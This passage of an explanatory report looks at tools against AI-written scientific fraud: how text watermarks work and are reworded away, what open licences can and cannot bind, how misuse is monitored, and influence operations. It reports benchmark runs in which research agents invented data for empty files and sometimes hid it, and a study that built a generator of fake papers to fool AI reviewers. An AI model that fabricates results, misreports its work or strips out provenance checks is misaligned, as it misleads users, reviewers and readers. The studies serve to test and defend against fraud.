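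In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple watermarking scheme. Before each new token, the program uses a hash function to turn the previous token into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. It uses this number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's scores for the green tokens before converting the scores into probabilities.

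Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" were equally likely and only "grey" was green, the model would choose "grey" about 88% of the time. An almost certain token stays almost certain, so the model still writes "Obama" after "Barack" even when "Obama" is red.

The detector does not need the model. It recreates the green list for each position, counts the green tokens in the text and calculates

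z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Here T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and G is the number of green tokens the detector found. A text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far G usually strays from γT by chance. So z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

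If a quarter of the vocabulary is on the green list, an unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, z is 40/6.1, or about 6.5, which would happen by chance in about one text in 30 billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would exceed. A detector with that threshold would probably flag none of the 9,900 genuine papers in the earlier example of a publisher, where a less accurate detector flagged 495.

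Shorter texts give weaker evidence:

| Text | Expected green tokens | Green tokens found | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage of 200 tokens | 50 | 90 (45%) | 6.5 |
| Very short abstract, 80 tokens | 20 | 36 (45%) | 4.1 |
| The same abstract, full of fixed terms and figures | 20 | 28 (35%) | 2.1 |
| Full paper, 5,000 tokens | 1,250 | 1,750 (35%) | 16.3 |

An 80-token abstract barely passes the threshold. If drug names and measurements limit the model's choices so that only 35% of the tokens are green, the detector misses it. A full paper with the same percentage of green tokens is still easy to detect.

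The formula also overstates the evidence from short texts. It relies on the normal curve, which is a good approximation for large samples, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains. For the abstract with 36 green tokens, the normal curve puts the probability of a chance result at about 1 in 55,000, but an exact calculation gives about 1 in 13,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small Meta model, with half the vocabulary marked green. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and the detector identified 98.4% of the passages. Most of the passages it missed allowed little choice of wording, typically because the model had reproduced memorized human text. The prompts resembled news articles, which probably allow more choice of wording than the methods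 section of a paper.

Repetition can cause false alarms in scientific writing. If "volume" is green after "tumour", a person who writes "tumour volume" sixty times gets sixty green tokens from one coincidence. A detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

### Tournament sampling

The green list slightly changes what a model tends to write. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, which is designed to avoid this by picking each token through a small knockout tournament.

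The program first hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key. It uses the resulting number to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. It then draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, eight for a tournament of three rounds, so a likely token can enter several times. In each round, the program pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher score for that round, breaking ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

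Suppose the model has to fill the gap in "Tumour growth was … slower" and draws "markedly" three times, "substantially" three times, and "clearly" and "much" once each.

| Round | Words with a score of 1 | Pairs | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | substantially, clearly | markedly/substantially, markedly/clearly, markedly/much, substantially/substantially | substantially, clearly, much (tie), substantially |
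| 2 | clearly | substantially/clearly, much/substantially | clearly, substantially (tie) |
| 3 | substantially | clearly/substantially | substantially |

A different key or different preceding words would change the scores, and "markedly" might win. A random score is as likely to help a word as to hurt it, so over many keys each word wins as often as the unmarked model would have chosen it. A small drawback is that answers to the same question become somewhat more alike.

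To check a text, the detector adds up the scores of all its tokens in all rounds and divides by mT, where m is the number of rounds and T the number of tokens. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. In the first round, two different words produce a winner with a score of 1 three times in four, while two copies of the same word do so only half the time. If C is the chance that both draws give the same word, the winner's average score is therefore

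0.5 + (1 − C)/4.

When two words are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. When one word has a probability of 99%, C is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505, so that token provides almost no evidence of the watermark. More rounds add evidence, though each adds less than the one before. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. That would mean drawing more than a billion candidates per token, but a faster version works on the whole list of probabilities at once. This version slowed one of Google's smaller models by 0.57%.

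Google then tested the watermark in Gemini by sending a random share of live queries to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unwatermarked one. It compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for the watermarked model and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference.

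The live test measured only whether users noticed a loss of quality. To test detection, the team used three small open-weight models and questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They allowed the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts and counted how many marked texts it found. The detection rate was higher for SynthID-Text than for Gumbel sampling, the best earlier method that leaves the model's probabilities intact on average. The difference was largest when the model had few plausible words to choose from. A stronger setting of SynthID-Text lowers quality somewhat, but its detection rate was substantially higher than that of the green-list method for the same loss.

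A journal would want a stricter threshold, since a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 99 of the publisher's 9,900 genuine papers. A full paper is long enough to allow that, but none of these tests used scientific papers.

### Who can check for the mark

Gemini's text carries the watermark, but editors have no way to test for it. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a representative first replied that text from the API was unmarked, then corrected this after asking colleagues. A later reply confirmed that no public tool can check text from Google's hosted models. In 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* announced a verification portal with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers, but the portal now accepts only images, video and audio. Google has also published the SynthID-Text code, which other developers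 can use to mark and check their own models' output, but they cannot check Gemini's without Google's key.

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act, and applies it worldwide. By December it covered the company's current models and, less reliably, some older ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions. Scientific journals are not among the examples, though a university investigating one of its researchers could presumably apply.

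OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, covers less. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company applies it to eligible users of ChatGPT and Codex in the European Union. Business customers elsewhere can turn it on for text generated through the API, but a paper mill is unlikely to do so. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) says that researchers will get access to the detector first.

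An editor with a suspicious paper would therefore have to ask each company separately to test it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's guide, points out that only the provider with the key can run the test and that nobody can independently confirm the result. This would be a serious problem in a misconduct hearing, where the accused author should be able to challenge the evidence. Claude's mark also cannot identify the user, so it could not link forty fake papers to the same mill.

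### Why OpenAI waited

The *Wall Street Journal* revealed OpenAI's unreleased watermark in August 2024. Staff had debated the project for about two years and the tool had been ready for about one, according to the *Journal* report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," said one person familiar with it. The tool was 99.9% effective at detecting ChatGPT's text, according to internal documents cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*. The documents also describe a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one (Willison, 2024).

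In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* on 4 August 2024, OpenAI explained its reservations about watermarking text. It had given priority to images and audio, which it considered riskier. Its text watermark survived local changes such as paraphrasing but was less robust when somebody reworked the whole text, and OpenAI judged that bad actors could get round it easily. The company also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Finally, even a low false-positive rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text.

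The last objection is fairly weak for scientific papers. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of 4, a search of 2.5 million unmarked papers, about as many as Topaz's team audited, would wrongly flag around 75. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce that to about one, and a full paper written by a marked model would usually still exceed it. The concern about second-language writers is harder to answer because the detector would correctly flag their papers, but readers would draw the wrong conclusion.

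Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed Gumbel sampling at OpenAI in 2022 but never published it as a paper. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he describes Google's SynthID as based on that proposal and the watermark in Anthropic's Claude as based on SynthID. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It added text watermarking in October, under the EU rules, while still calling it an early technology with significant limitations. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that editing could weaken the watermark in the company's own tests.

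The delay mattered because nobody can add a watermark to text already in circulation. Papers included unmarked text from ChatGPT throughout the years when invented references multiplied. A watermark would not have prevented this, but it could have let researchers count how many of the affected papers contained ChatGPT's text. Zhao and colleagues had to estimate that number indirectly from a change in trend.

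### What a mark reveals about a scientific paper

Much of a scientific paper leaves little room for a watermark. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct word after "Principia" is "Mathematica". Formulas, chemical names and genuine references also leave little choice of wording. If a fraudster pastes in a table of made-up tumour sizes, the model has to copy the figures exactly, so the false part of the paper carries almost no watermark.

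The watermark can influence numbers that the model makes up, because many digits are plausible when no true value constrains them. The same applies to the title of an invented reference. In principle, a strong mark in a column of results would be suspicious, since a model copying measured values should have no choice of digits. But a table may contain only a few dozen numbers, which provide about as little evidence as the short abstract. A lecturer's simulated data would also carry the same mark.

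Honest authors' papers can also carry the watermark, and its strength depends on the kind of help Claude gave. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the author's, and the detector may find nothing. A paper translated by Claude carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. A Chinese doctor who ran a real trial and had Claude translate the report would therefore get the same detector result as someone who had Claude write up an imaginary trial. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for press offices that use Claude to tidy or translate releases drafted by people.

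Suppose that a publisher receives 10,000 papers, of which 100 are fraudulent, and that 40% of the honest authors and 80% of the fraudsters used a model that watermarks its output to draft or translate their text. A perfect watermark detector would flag 3,960 honest papers and 80 fraudulent ones. About 2% of the flagged papers would be fraudulent, compared with 1% of all submissions, so the watermark would hardly help an editor decide whom to investigate.

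The shares are invented, but the problem would remain with more realistic ones as long as honest use is common. Like Grover's detector, a watermark shows only where a text came from. It is more useful when the origin matters, for instance if an author denies having used AI. Developers could also use it to keep machine-written text out of their training data, one of the purposes Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in mind.

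The absence of a watermark is even weaker evidence of a text's origin than its presence, because the text may come from a person, an older model, or an open-weight model whose user has left the watermark out. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on open-weight models is difficult. They also list spoofing, or putting a watermark on text the model did not write, as an unsolved problem. A campaigner could use spoofing to make a genuine vaccine study look machine-written.

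### Whether a watermark can survive rewriting

Some critics think no watermark can stop a determined person. A watermark depends on word choices that hardly affect the meaning, so anyone who can reword the text without changing its meaning can weaken the watermark. As models without watermarks improve, more people can use them to do this without making the text worse. If text can always be rewritten without losing quality, no watermark can both leave the quality unchanged and survive every rewrite.

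Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a realistic goal is to make evasion harder rather than impossible, so that most text from popular models remains identifiable. It expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high. Anthropic adds that it is debatable whether text is still AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. That argument may be fair for an essay, but it is weak for a fake clinical trial, because rewording the invented results doesn't make them any less false.

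In *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Abdalla and Vershynin (2025) propose another watermark, which they describe as unremovable even by an adversary with access to most of the model. The gaps in the title are cases where information is present in the data but extracting it would take an impractical amount of computing. The result is theoretical, and its guarantee depends on assumptions about what the adversary can do. *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?*, a forum essay, calculates how little text a watermark can fit into and concludes that making it robust greatly reduces its efficiency. This loss matters less for scientific papers than for abstracts or social media posts, because papers are longer.

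The critics are probably right about the worst cases of scientific disinformation. Someone who spends weeks inventing a trial can spend another hour rewording the report to remove the watermark. But most invented references probably come from careless authors, who have no particular reason to do so.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Commercial detectors such as Pangram work without the developer's help, so they can also cover open-weight models. They look for habits of style. Anthropic mentions the "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" construction and a fondness for the word "quietly". Dathathri and colleagues warn that such detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, may wrongly accuse non-native speakers more often, and need retraining as models change. OpenAI discontinued its own classifier in 2023, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.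 A developer could instead store everything its hosted model writes and search the archive for a match, but this would mean keeping every user's conversations.

All these methods concern where the words came from. Huang, Peng and Qu (*TAB-AUDIT*, 2026) instead examined the results that papers report. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers about language-processing software, with invented results, and compared them with 1,012 recent human-written papers on closely related topics.

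Their main idea is that a model can imitate the headings of a results table more easily than the numbers. They separated each table into its text and its digits, and used another language model to measure each part's perplexity, or how unexpected it was. In the fabricated papers, the headings looked conventional but the digits were more often unusual for that kind of table. Real tables also had more consistent arithmetic, probably because researchers report differences and percentage changes calculated from other values in the same row. A program that combines many simple decision rules turned these clues into one score per paper.

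Huang and colleagues report performance as AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated paper scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Papers from GPT-4o, the model used in training | 0.987 |
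| Papers from GPT-5.2, which the detector had not seen | 0.883 |
| Three doctoral students judging 50 separate tables | 0.66 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the fall in AUROC from 0.987 to 0.883 would cut the share of fabricated papers a detector catches from about 79% to about 26%. This assumes that the scores of real and fabricated papers follow normal curves of equal width. Among the publisher's 10,000 papers, the detector with the lower AUROC would find about 26 of the 100 fabricated ones and wrongly flag 99 real ones.

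Part of the detector's score may reflect machine authorship rather than fabrication, because a model wrote every fabricated paper in the test and people wrote every real one. A fairer test would add real experiments written up by a model and results made up by a person. The method may also need changes for medicine, where a table of patients' ages and tumour sizes has little in common with a software comparison.

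Even so, odd-looking data are a better reason to question a paper than machine-written prose. A journal could use the score to decide which authors to ask for their raw data, which an honest research group should usually be able to provide.

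## The AI Scientist: disclosure terms and openly released systems

Developers cannot easily enforce watermarks or most other safeguards on software that people run themselves. Since 2024, such software has included programs that carry out a whole research project and write the paper. One of the best known is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released with its code in August 2024.

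Sakana AI labels the papers it generates, got permission before testing them on human reviewers, and has reportedly made disclosure a condition of using the newer version of The AI Scientist. These precautions depend almost entirely on the goodwill of whoever runs the program.

### From a topic to a manuscript

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Scientist works. The system studies machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. The user supplies a broad topic. A language model proposes ideas, searches the literature and drops any ideas that are too close to existing work. It then writes and runs code for the experiments, and tries to fix the code when it fails. The newer version explores many variants of an experiment at once and develops the most promising ones. The system then plots the results, writes the paper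 and adds references, and a separate program reviews the paper.

A run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. According to *AI Scientist-v2*, a blog post by software developer Hoang Yell, the experiments cost $15 to $20 and the writing costs about $5.

The AI Scientist is designed to run the experiments it reports, so it is not a tool for fraud. However, it makes mistakes, including faulty code and inaccurate citations. One of its papers credited a well-known type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 work by someone else. A user who published such a paper without checking it would spread misinformation. Someone who wanted to deceive readers could also use the part of the program that writes papers without running any experiments.

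### The 2025 workshop experiment

Sakana AI and its university partners tested whether the system's papers could pass human peer review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop covered ideas in deep learning that had not worked as hoped. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes the terms of the test. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers agreed to it, and the University of British Columbia's ethics board approved it. The team submitted only three of the 43 papers under review, to avoid overburdening the reviewers. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them. The team decided in advance to withdraw its papers whatever the outcome.

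One paper, about a training method that had failed to help, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The team withdrew the highest-scoring paper before the organisers made a final decision, but the organisers told the team they would very probably have accepted it.

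One acceptance from three submissions was a modest success. People had picked out the most promising ideas and results at each stage, so this rate doesn't measure the quality of the system's raw output. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. But a paper mill's customers usually just need a publication of some kind, even a modest one.

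The team ran the experiment carefully, and other developers could copy its terms. However, the precautions were all voluntary, and none was built into the software. In April 2025 Sakana AI published the code of the version that had written the successful paper. Anyone could then submit its output to another workshop without asking the organisers.

### Labels and disclosure terms

Sakana AI marks all the papers it generates so that their origin is clear, and recommends that others do the same. Readers can see this mark without a detector, unlike the statistical watermarks in Gemini's or Claude's text. The mark is also easier to remove, because the AI Scientist writes its papers in LaTeX, an editable document format, and whoever runs it can delete the mark before producing the final file.

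Yell reports that the newer version of The AI Scientist has a custom licence requiring anyone who publishes the system's output to disclose that an AI wrote it. But in March 2026, Lu and colleagues gave the licence for both versions as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such rule. Ecosyste.ms' *The AI Scientist*, a catalogue entry for the original version, had also listed Apache 2.0 in December 2024.

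If the disclosure rule came after the Apache 2.0 license, people who obtained the code under that license can keep using their copy without disclosing anything, because Apache 2.0 grants its permissions irrevocably. By December 2024, GitHub users had made 1,167 copies of the original repository.

Even a clear licence would be hard to enforce against someone who means to deceive. Sakana AI would have to notice the paper, prove that its program had written it, identify the user, and sue in a country whose courts would take the case. Breaking a disclosure rule also hides the evidence, because a generated paper without the label looks like any other paper.

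The rule still makes the developer's expectations clear to honest researchers, and a company with lawyers would probably follow it. It could also help a university that already has evidence against an employee, because the employee could not easily claim that disclosure was optional.

### Use restrictions on open-weight models

Sakana AI's custom licence is based on the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, a family of licences that restrict what people may do with published software and models. The initiative behind them, also called Responsible AI Licenses, aims to let developers share their work while keeping some control over its use. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2022) reproduces one of these licences, under which anyone who uses the software accepts the terms. This makes it easier to bind users but does not identify them. By January 2024, more than 41,000 repositories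 on Hugging Face had a RAIL licence.

The terms for open-weight models vary widely. The licence of the 2022 model BLOOM forbids spreading verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others". Someone who invented a cancer trial to sell a herbal extract could argue that their purpose was profit, but they would still breach the licence's separate ban on spreading generated text without stating that a machine wrote it. Meta's policy for Llama 2 bans deception more broadly, including fraud, disinformation and passing off the model's output as human work. DeepSeek-R1 has the MIT licence, which does not restrict how the model is used.

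No developer appears to have publicly enforced one of these clauses over scientific disinformation, perhaps partly because nobody has much to gain from a lawsuit. The people harmed are patients and readers, who are not parties to the licence, and the developer would have to pay to prove that its own model had contributed to a fraud.

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) tried a cheaper form of enforcement in its ImpACT licences, which provide for public reporting of violators. This could deter a university laboratory or a company with a reputation to lose, but probably not a paper mill, which can change its name.

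### What remains after release

Publishing code gives up less control than publishing a model's weights. The program Sakana AI published organises the research, but by default it sends requests to hosted models such as Claude and GPT-4o. Anthropic and OpenAI can still filter those requests and close the accounts behind them, though dishonest requests would be hard to spot. A user can avoid these controls by editing the code to call an open-weight model.

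| Safeguard | Published code that uses a hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on the developer's servers | Remain, under the model company's control | Lost |
| Usage monitoring and account closure | Remain, under the model company's control | Lost |
| Recall | The company can withdraw the model, but nobody can recall the code | Lost |
| Trained refusals | Remain | Present at first, but removable |
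| Choice of training data | Remains | Partly remains |
| Licence | Applies, but is hard to enforce | Applies, but is hard to enforce |

Once users have a model's weights, they can undo its trained refusals by fine-tuning. Withdrawing the model at that point achieves little, as Galactica's weights are still available years after Meta closed the demo. Leaving material out of the training data works differently, because prompting cannot make a model recall something it never learned, although users can still fine-tune it on the missing material.

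In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how difficult such reteaching is. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out text about dangerous biology for some of them, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training. Filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

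That exception makes filtering a poor defence against scientific disinformation. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is specialised and appears in relatively few documents, so a developer can remove most of it and leave the model's other knowledge of biology largely intact. A fabricated report of a cancer trial needs only the structure, statistical vocabulary and cautious tone of a medical paper, rather than rare facts. A model learns these from genuine papers, and removing those papers would also leave it unable to help write an accurate report.

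Filtering can still reduce accidental errors. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) cites a study in which medical misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data led a model to produce harmful content, though the model still passed standard medical exams. In a trillion-token corpus, 0.001% is 10 million tokens. A filter would have to be very thorough to keep out so little text, and ordinary exam scores would not show whether it had succeeded.

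### Fabrication that nobody requested

Research agents can also invent results for users who never asked them to. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 research tasks that cannot be finished honestly. In some, the data file is empty. In others, the agent lacks a required tool, or the laboratory notes leave out essential steps. The correct response is to stop and explain the problem. SciIntBench is a different test.

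The researchers gave seven models the same simple set of tools for running code, handling files and writing reports. They classed 36 of the 231 runs, or 15.6%, as misconduct. Adding runs with methodological problems but no misconduct brought the total to 34.2%. Misconduct occurred in one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 33 runs, two of GPT-5.2's, three of DeepSeek V3.2's and 12 of the runs by a model from the Kimi family.

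Claude failed only once, but the failure was serious. It had to analyse industrial sensor readings, but the file contained only nine column headings. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature figures, and recommended a maintenance schedule for machines that did not appear in the file.

Part of the problem lay in the instructions. They told the agent not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before it had finished the report. The team reran the three missing-data tasks three times per model, with and without that pressure:

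| Missing-data tasks, 63 runs each | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the report with made-up data | 36 (57.1%) | 35 (55.6%) |
| Agent did not disclose this | 13 (20.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |

Without the pressure, the agents made up data about as often but nearly always admitted it. A developer of a research system could get most of that benefit by deleting a few lines from the system's standing instructions, though users can put them back if the code is published.

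Yang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that every model made up data in all three of these tasks. Their own count from the repeated runs, 36 out of 63, shows that the agents often did not. The overall rates are also rough, because each type of problem had only three tasks and the researchers graded the runs themselves without measuring how well they agreed. The pressure in the original instructions may have raised the misconduct rate.

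Disclosure helps only if readers see it. Some agents mentioned a limitation in one section but left the unsupported findings and recommendations unchanged elsewhere. A user could copy the results table and leave out the limitation, deliberately or by accident.

### Papers without experiments

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a program that fabricates papers, to test whether AI reviewers would accept them. They started from the AI Scientist's code, kept its most basic writing prompts and removed the experiments. GPT-5 then invented results, drew graphs of them and wrote the papers, using five ways of making weak or false work look convincing.

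Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored each paper. To set a realistic standard, the team first had the models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A threshold of 7 gave roughly the same acceptance rate for these submissions as the conference's 32%. Papers scoring above the more lenient threshold of 6.67 had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by people.

| How the program made the paper convincing | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
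|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed exceptional improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Chose flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hid a gap in a mathematical proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Used all five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter threshold, papers that claimed exceptional improvements passed about twice as often as real submissions. The reviewers sometimes flagged a paper as suspicious but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Depending on the method, o3 did this for between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged.

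Asking the models to look for fabrication did not help much. In a test with 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, o3 did best, catching 81.6% of the fabricated papers while reviewing them, but it also flagged 44.9% of the real ones. If 100 of the earlier publisher's 10,000 submissions were fraudulent, o3 would flag about 82 of those and 4,445 honest papers. The other two models caught none when they had to review and detect at the same time. Acceptance rates rose when the review included a check for fabrication, from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold.

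The study covered only machine-learning papers, and no people reviewed them. The reviewing models, now well out of date, read each paper once and could not search the literature or run code. Newer models with such tools might do much better, but a conference that replaced its human reviewers with a simple AI panel in 2025 would have been easy to fool. Lu and colleagues' own automated reviewer was also lenient. It accepted 52% of the 2025 submissions that the conference had rejected, whereas human committees at another conference accepted only 17% of the papers that a second committee rejected.

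Jiang and colleagues were more cautious with their code than Sakana AI. They planned to publish the fabricated papers and the evaluation tools, but to give the paper generator only to approved users who declare their purpose and agree not to distribute fabricated research. This is a stronger safeguard than a licence alone because a fraudster has to apply before getting the program. However, it would probably delay a fraudster only briefly, since the program the generator is based on is public and the paper outlines the five methods.

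### How far a developer can rely on journals and archives

Once people can run a system privately, most of the remaining checks fall to those who receive its papers. In 2026 arXiv introduced one-year bans for authors whose submissions clearly show that nobody checked a model's output, for instance by citing papers that do not exist. The bans should reduce carelessness among working scientists in fields where everyone posts on arXiv. But their effect depends on moderators catching violations, and Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv's moderators had been missing most invented references.

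The bans are much less of a threat to a deliberate fraudster. A fraudster who checks every reference leaves no such evidence, and a paper mill can submit under other names. Our herbal-extract trial would more likely go to a medical journal, where an arXiv ban has no direct effect.

The number of papers the system could produce is another difficulty. At Yell's prices, a thousand runs of the AI Scientist would cost $20,000 to $25,000. If each run produced a paper and three reviewers each spent three hours on it, the reviews would take 9,000 hours of unpaid work. Sakana AI could limit itself to three submissions, but it cannot impose that limit on other users.

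Jiang and colleagues suggest that a paper flagged for integrity concerns should need a senior reviewer's approval before acceptance, and that its authors should be able to respond. Yang and colleagues want reviewers to see the full record of what an agent did as well as the finished report. Developers could make this easier by having their systems save the code, data and logs in a standard package, so that journals could require the package and rerun the code. This would make it harder to pass off fabricated machine-learning results, but not fabricated clinical trials.

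## OpenAI and Anthropic misuse reports: monitoring use after release

The developer of a hosted model can monitor how accounts use it and sometimes catch a false paper before a journal receives the paper and can check it.

Most of what monitoring requires has to be ready when the model is released. A developer cannot search conversations it never stored, or link accounts if it kept no record of who opened them. It needs trained investigators, and terms of use that let them read conversations and set out what leads to suspension. It also has to decide how long to keep its logs. A fake trial may reach print six months after somebody wrote it, and a developer that deletes conversations after one month could not find the one that produced it. These preparations have mattered more since OpenAI decided in 2025 to deal with persuasion through monitoring instead of pre-release tests.

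### From a flag to a suspension

Monitoring usually starts with automatic flags. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that examine users' requests and Claude's answers, before or after delivery. They resemble the filters on health chatbots, but a flag can prompt an investigation without blocking anything, so a false alarm does less harm to the user.

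A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss a pattern that spans hundreds. Anthropic therefore also uses models to summarise conversations in bulk, with a tool that *Clio* (2024) compares to Google Trends. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the tool's main steps. A model describes what each user asked for and leaves out names and other personal details. The tool groups similar descriptions, summarises each group, and discards groups with too few users or conversations, for example fewer than 50. Another model then scores each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. Staff can learn what people commonly use Claude for without reading their conversations.

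Clio's privacy rules make rare uses hard to detect. One false cancer trial would go unnoticed in a large group of requests to edit medical manuscripts, and so might forty from a paper mill.

Next, investigators link accounts that share technical details or unusual habits. The clearest example in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts. This person used software to request invented political news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts, and Anthropic has since built detectors for that behaviour.

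People then have to work out what the accounts are for by reading conversations, searching the web for matching text and comparing their findings with outside reporting. Anthropic points out that it may see an operation while somebody is still building it, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once the posts are circulating. However, Anthropic loses sight of the material when it leaves Claude.

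If the investigators confirm misuse, the company suspends the accounts and may notify platforms, other AI companies or the authorities. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its report through outside tips, one from a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries and one from OpenAI.

### Three influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The table compares three such operations, one each from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Anthropic's 2026 report. Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

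| Operation | What the model wrote | How the company found it | Accounts | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Social media posts promoting a supposed think tank | Investigation of AI-written posts | A "cluster", number not given | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| "No Bell" (OpenAI) | Posts and long articles about African politics | Lead from Meta | 1 | Readers of African news sites; about 3,000 followers on the largest Facebook page mentioned | Low 4 |
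| Fake local newsrooms (Anthropic) | Original and rewritten news stories | Investigations already under way | 1 | Little visible engagement | 2 |

The Burke Institute comes closest to scientific disinformation. Its website claimed famous scholars as experts and published research articles alongside a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong names. A report on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, describes all 34 as misattributed, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. A professor listed as an expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with the institute. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank.

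ChatGPT did not write the articles, so neither a refusal nor a watermark could have exposed the false authorship. A request for a LinkedIn post about a migration report also looks harmless. OpenAI discovered the copied research only by following the promotional posts back to the website.

Many of the "No Bell" articles appeared under the name of an invented scholar, Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles but no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research database or the university's library. The operation got its rating because editors didn't make the same search, which would have taken a few minutes.

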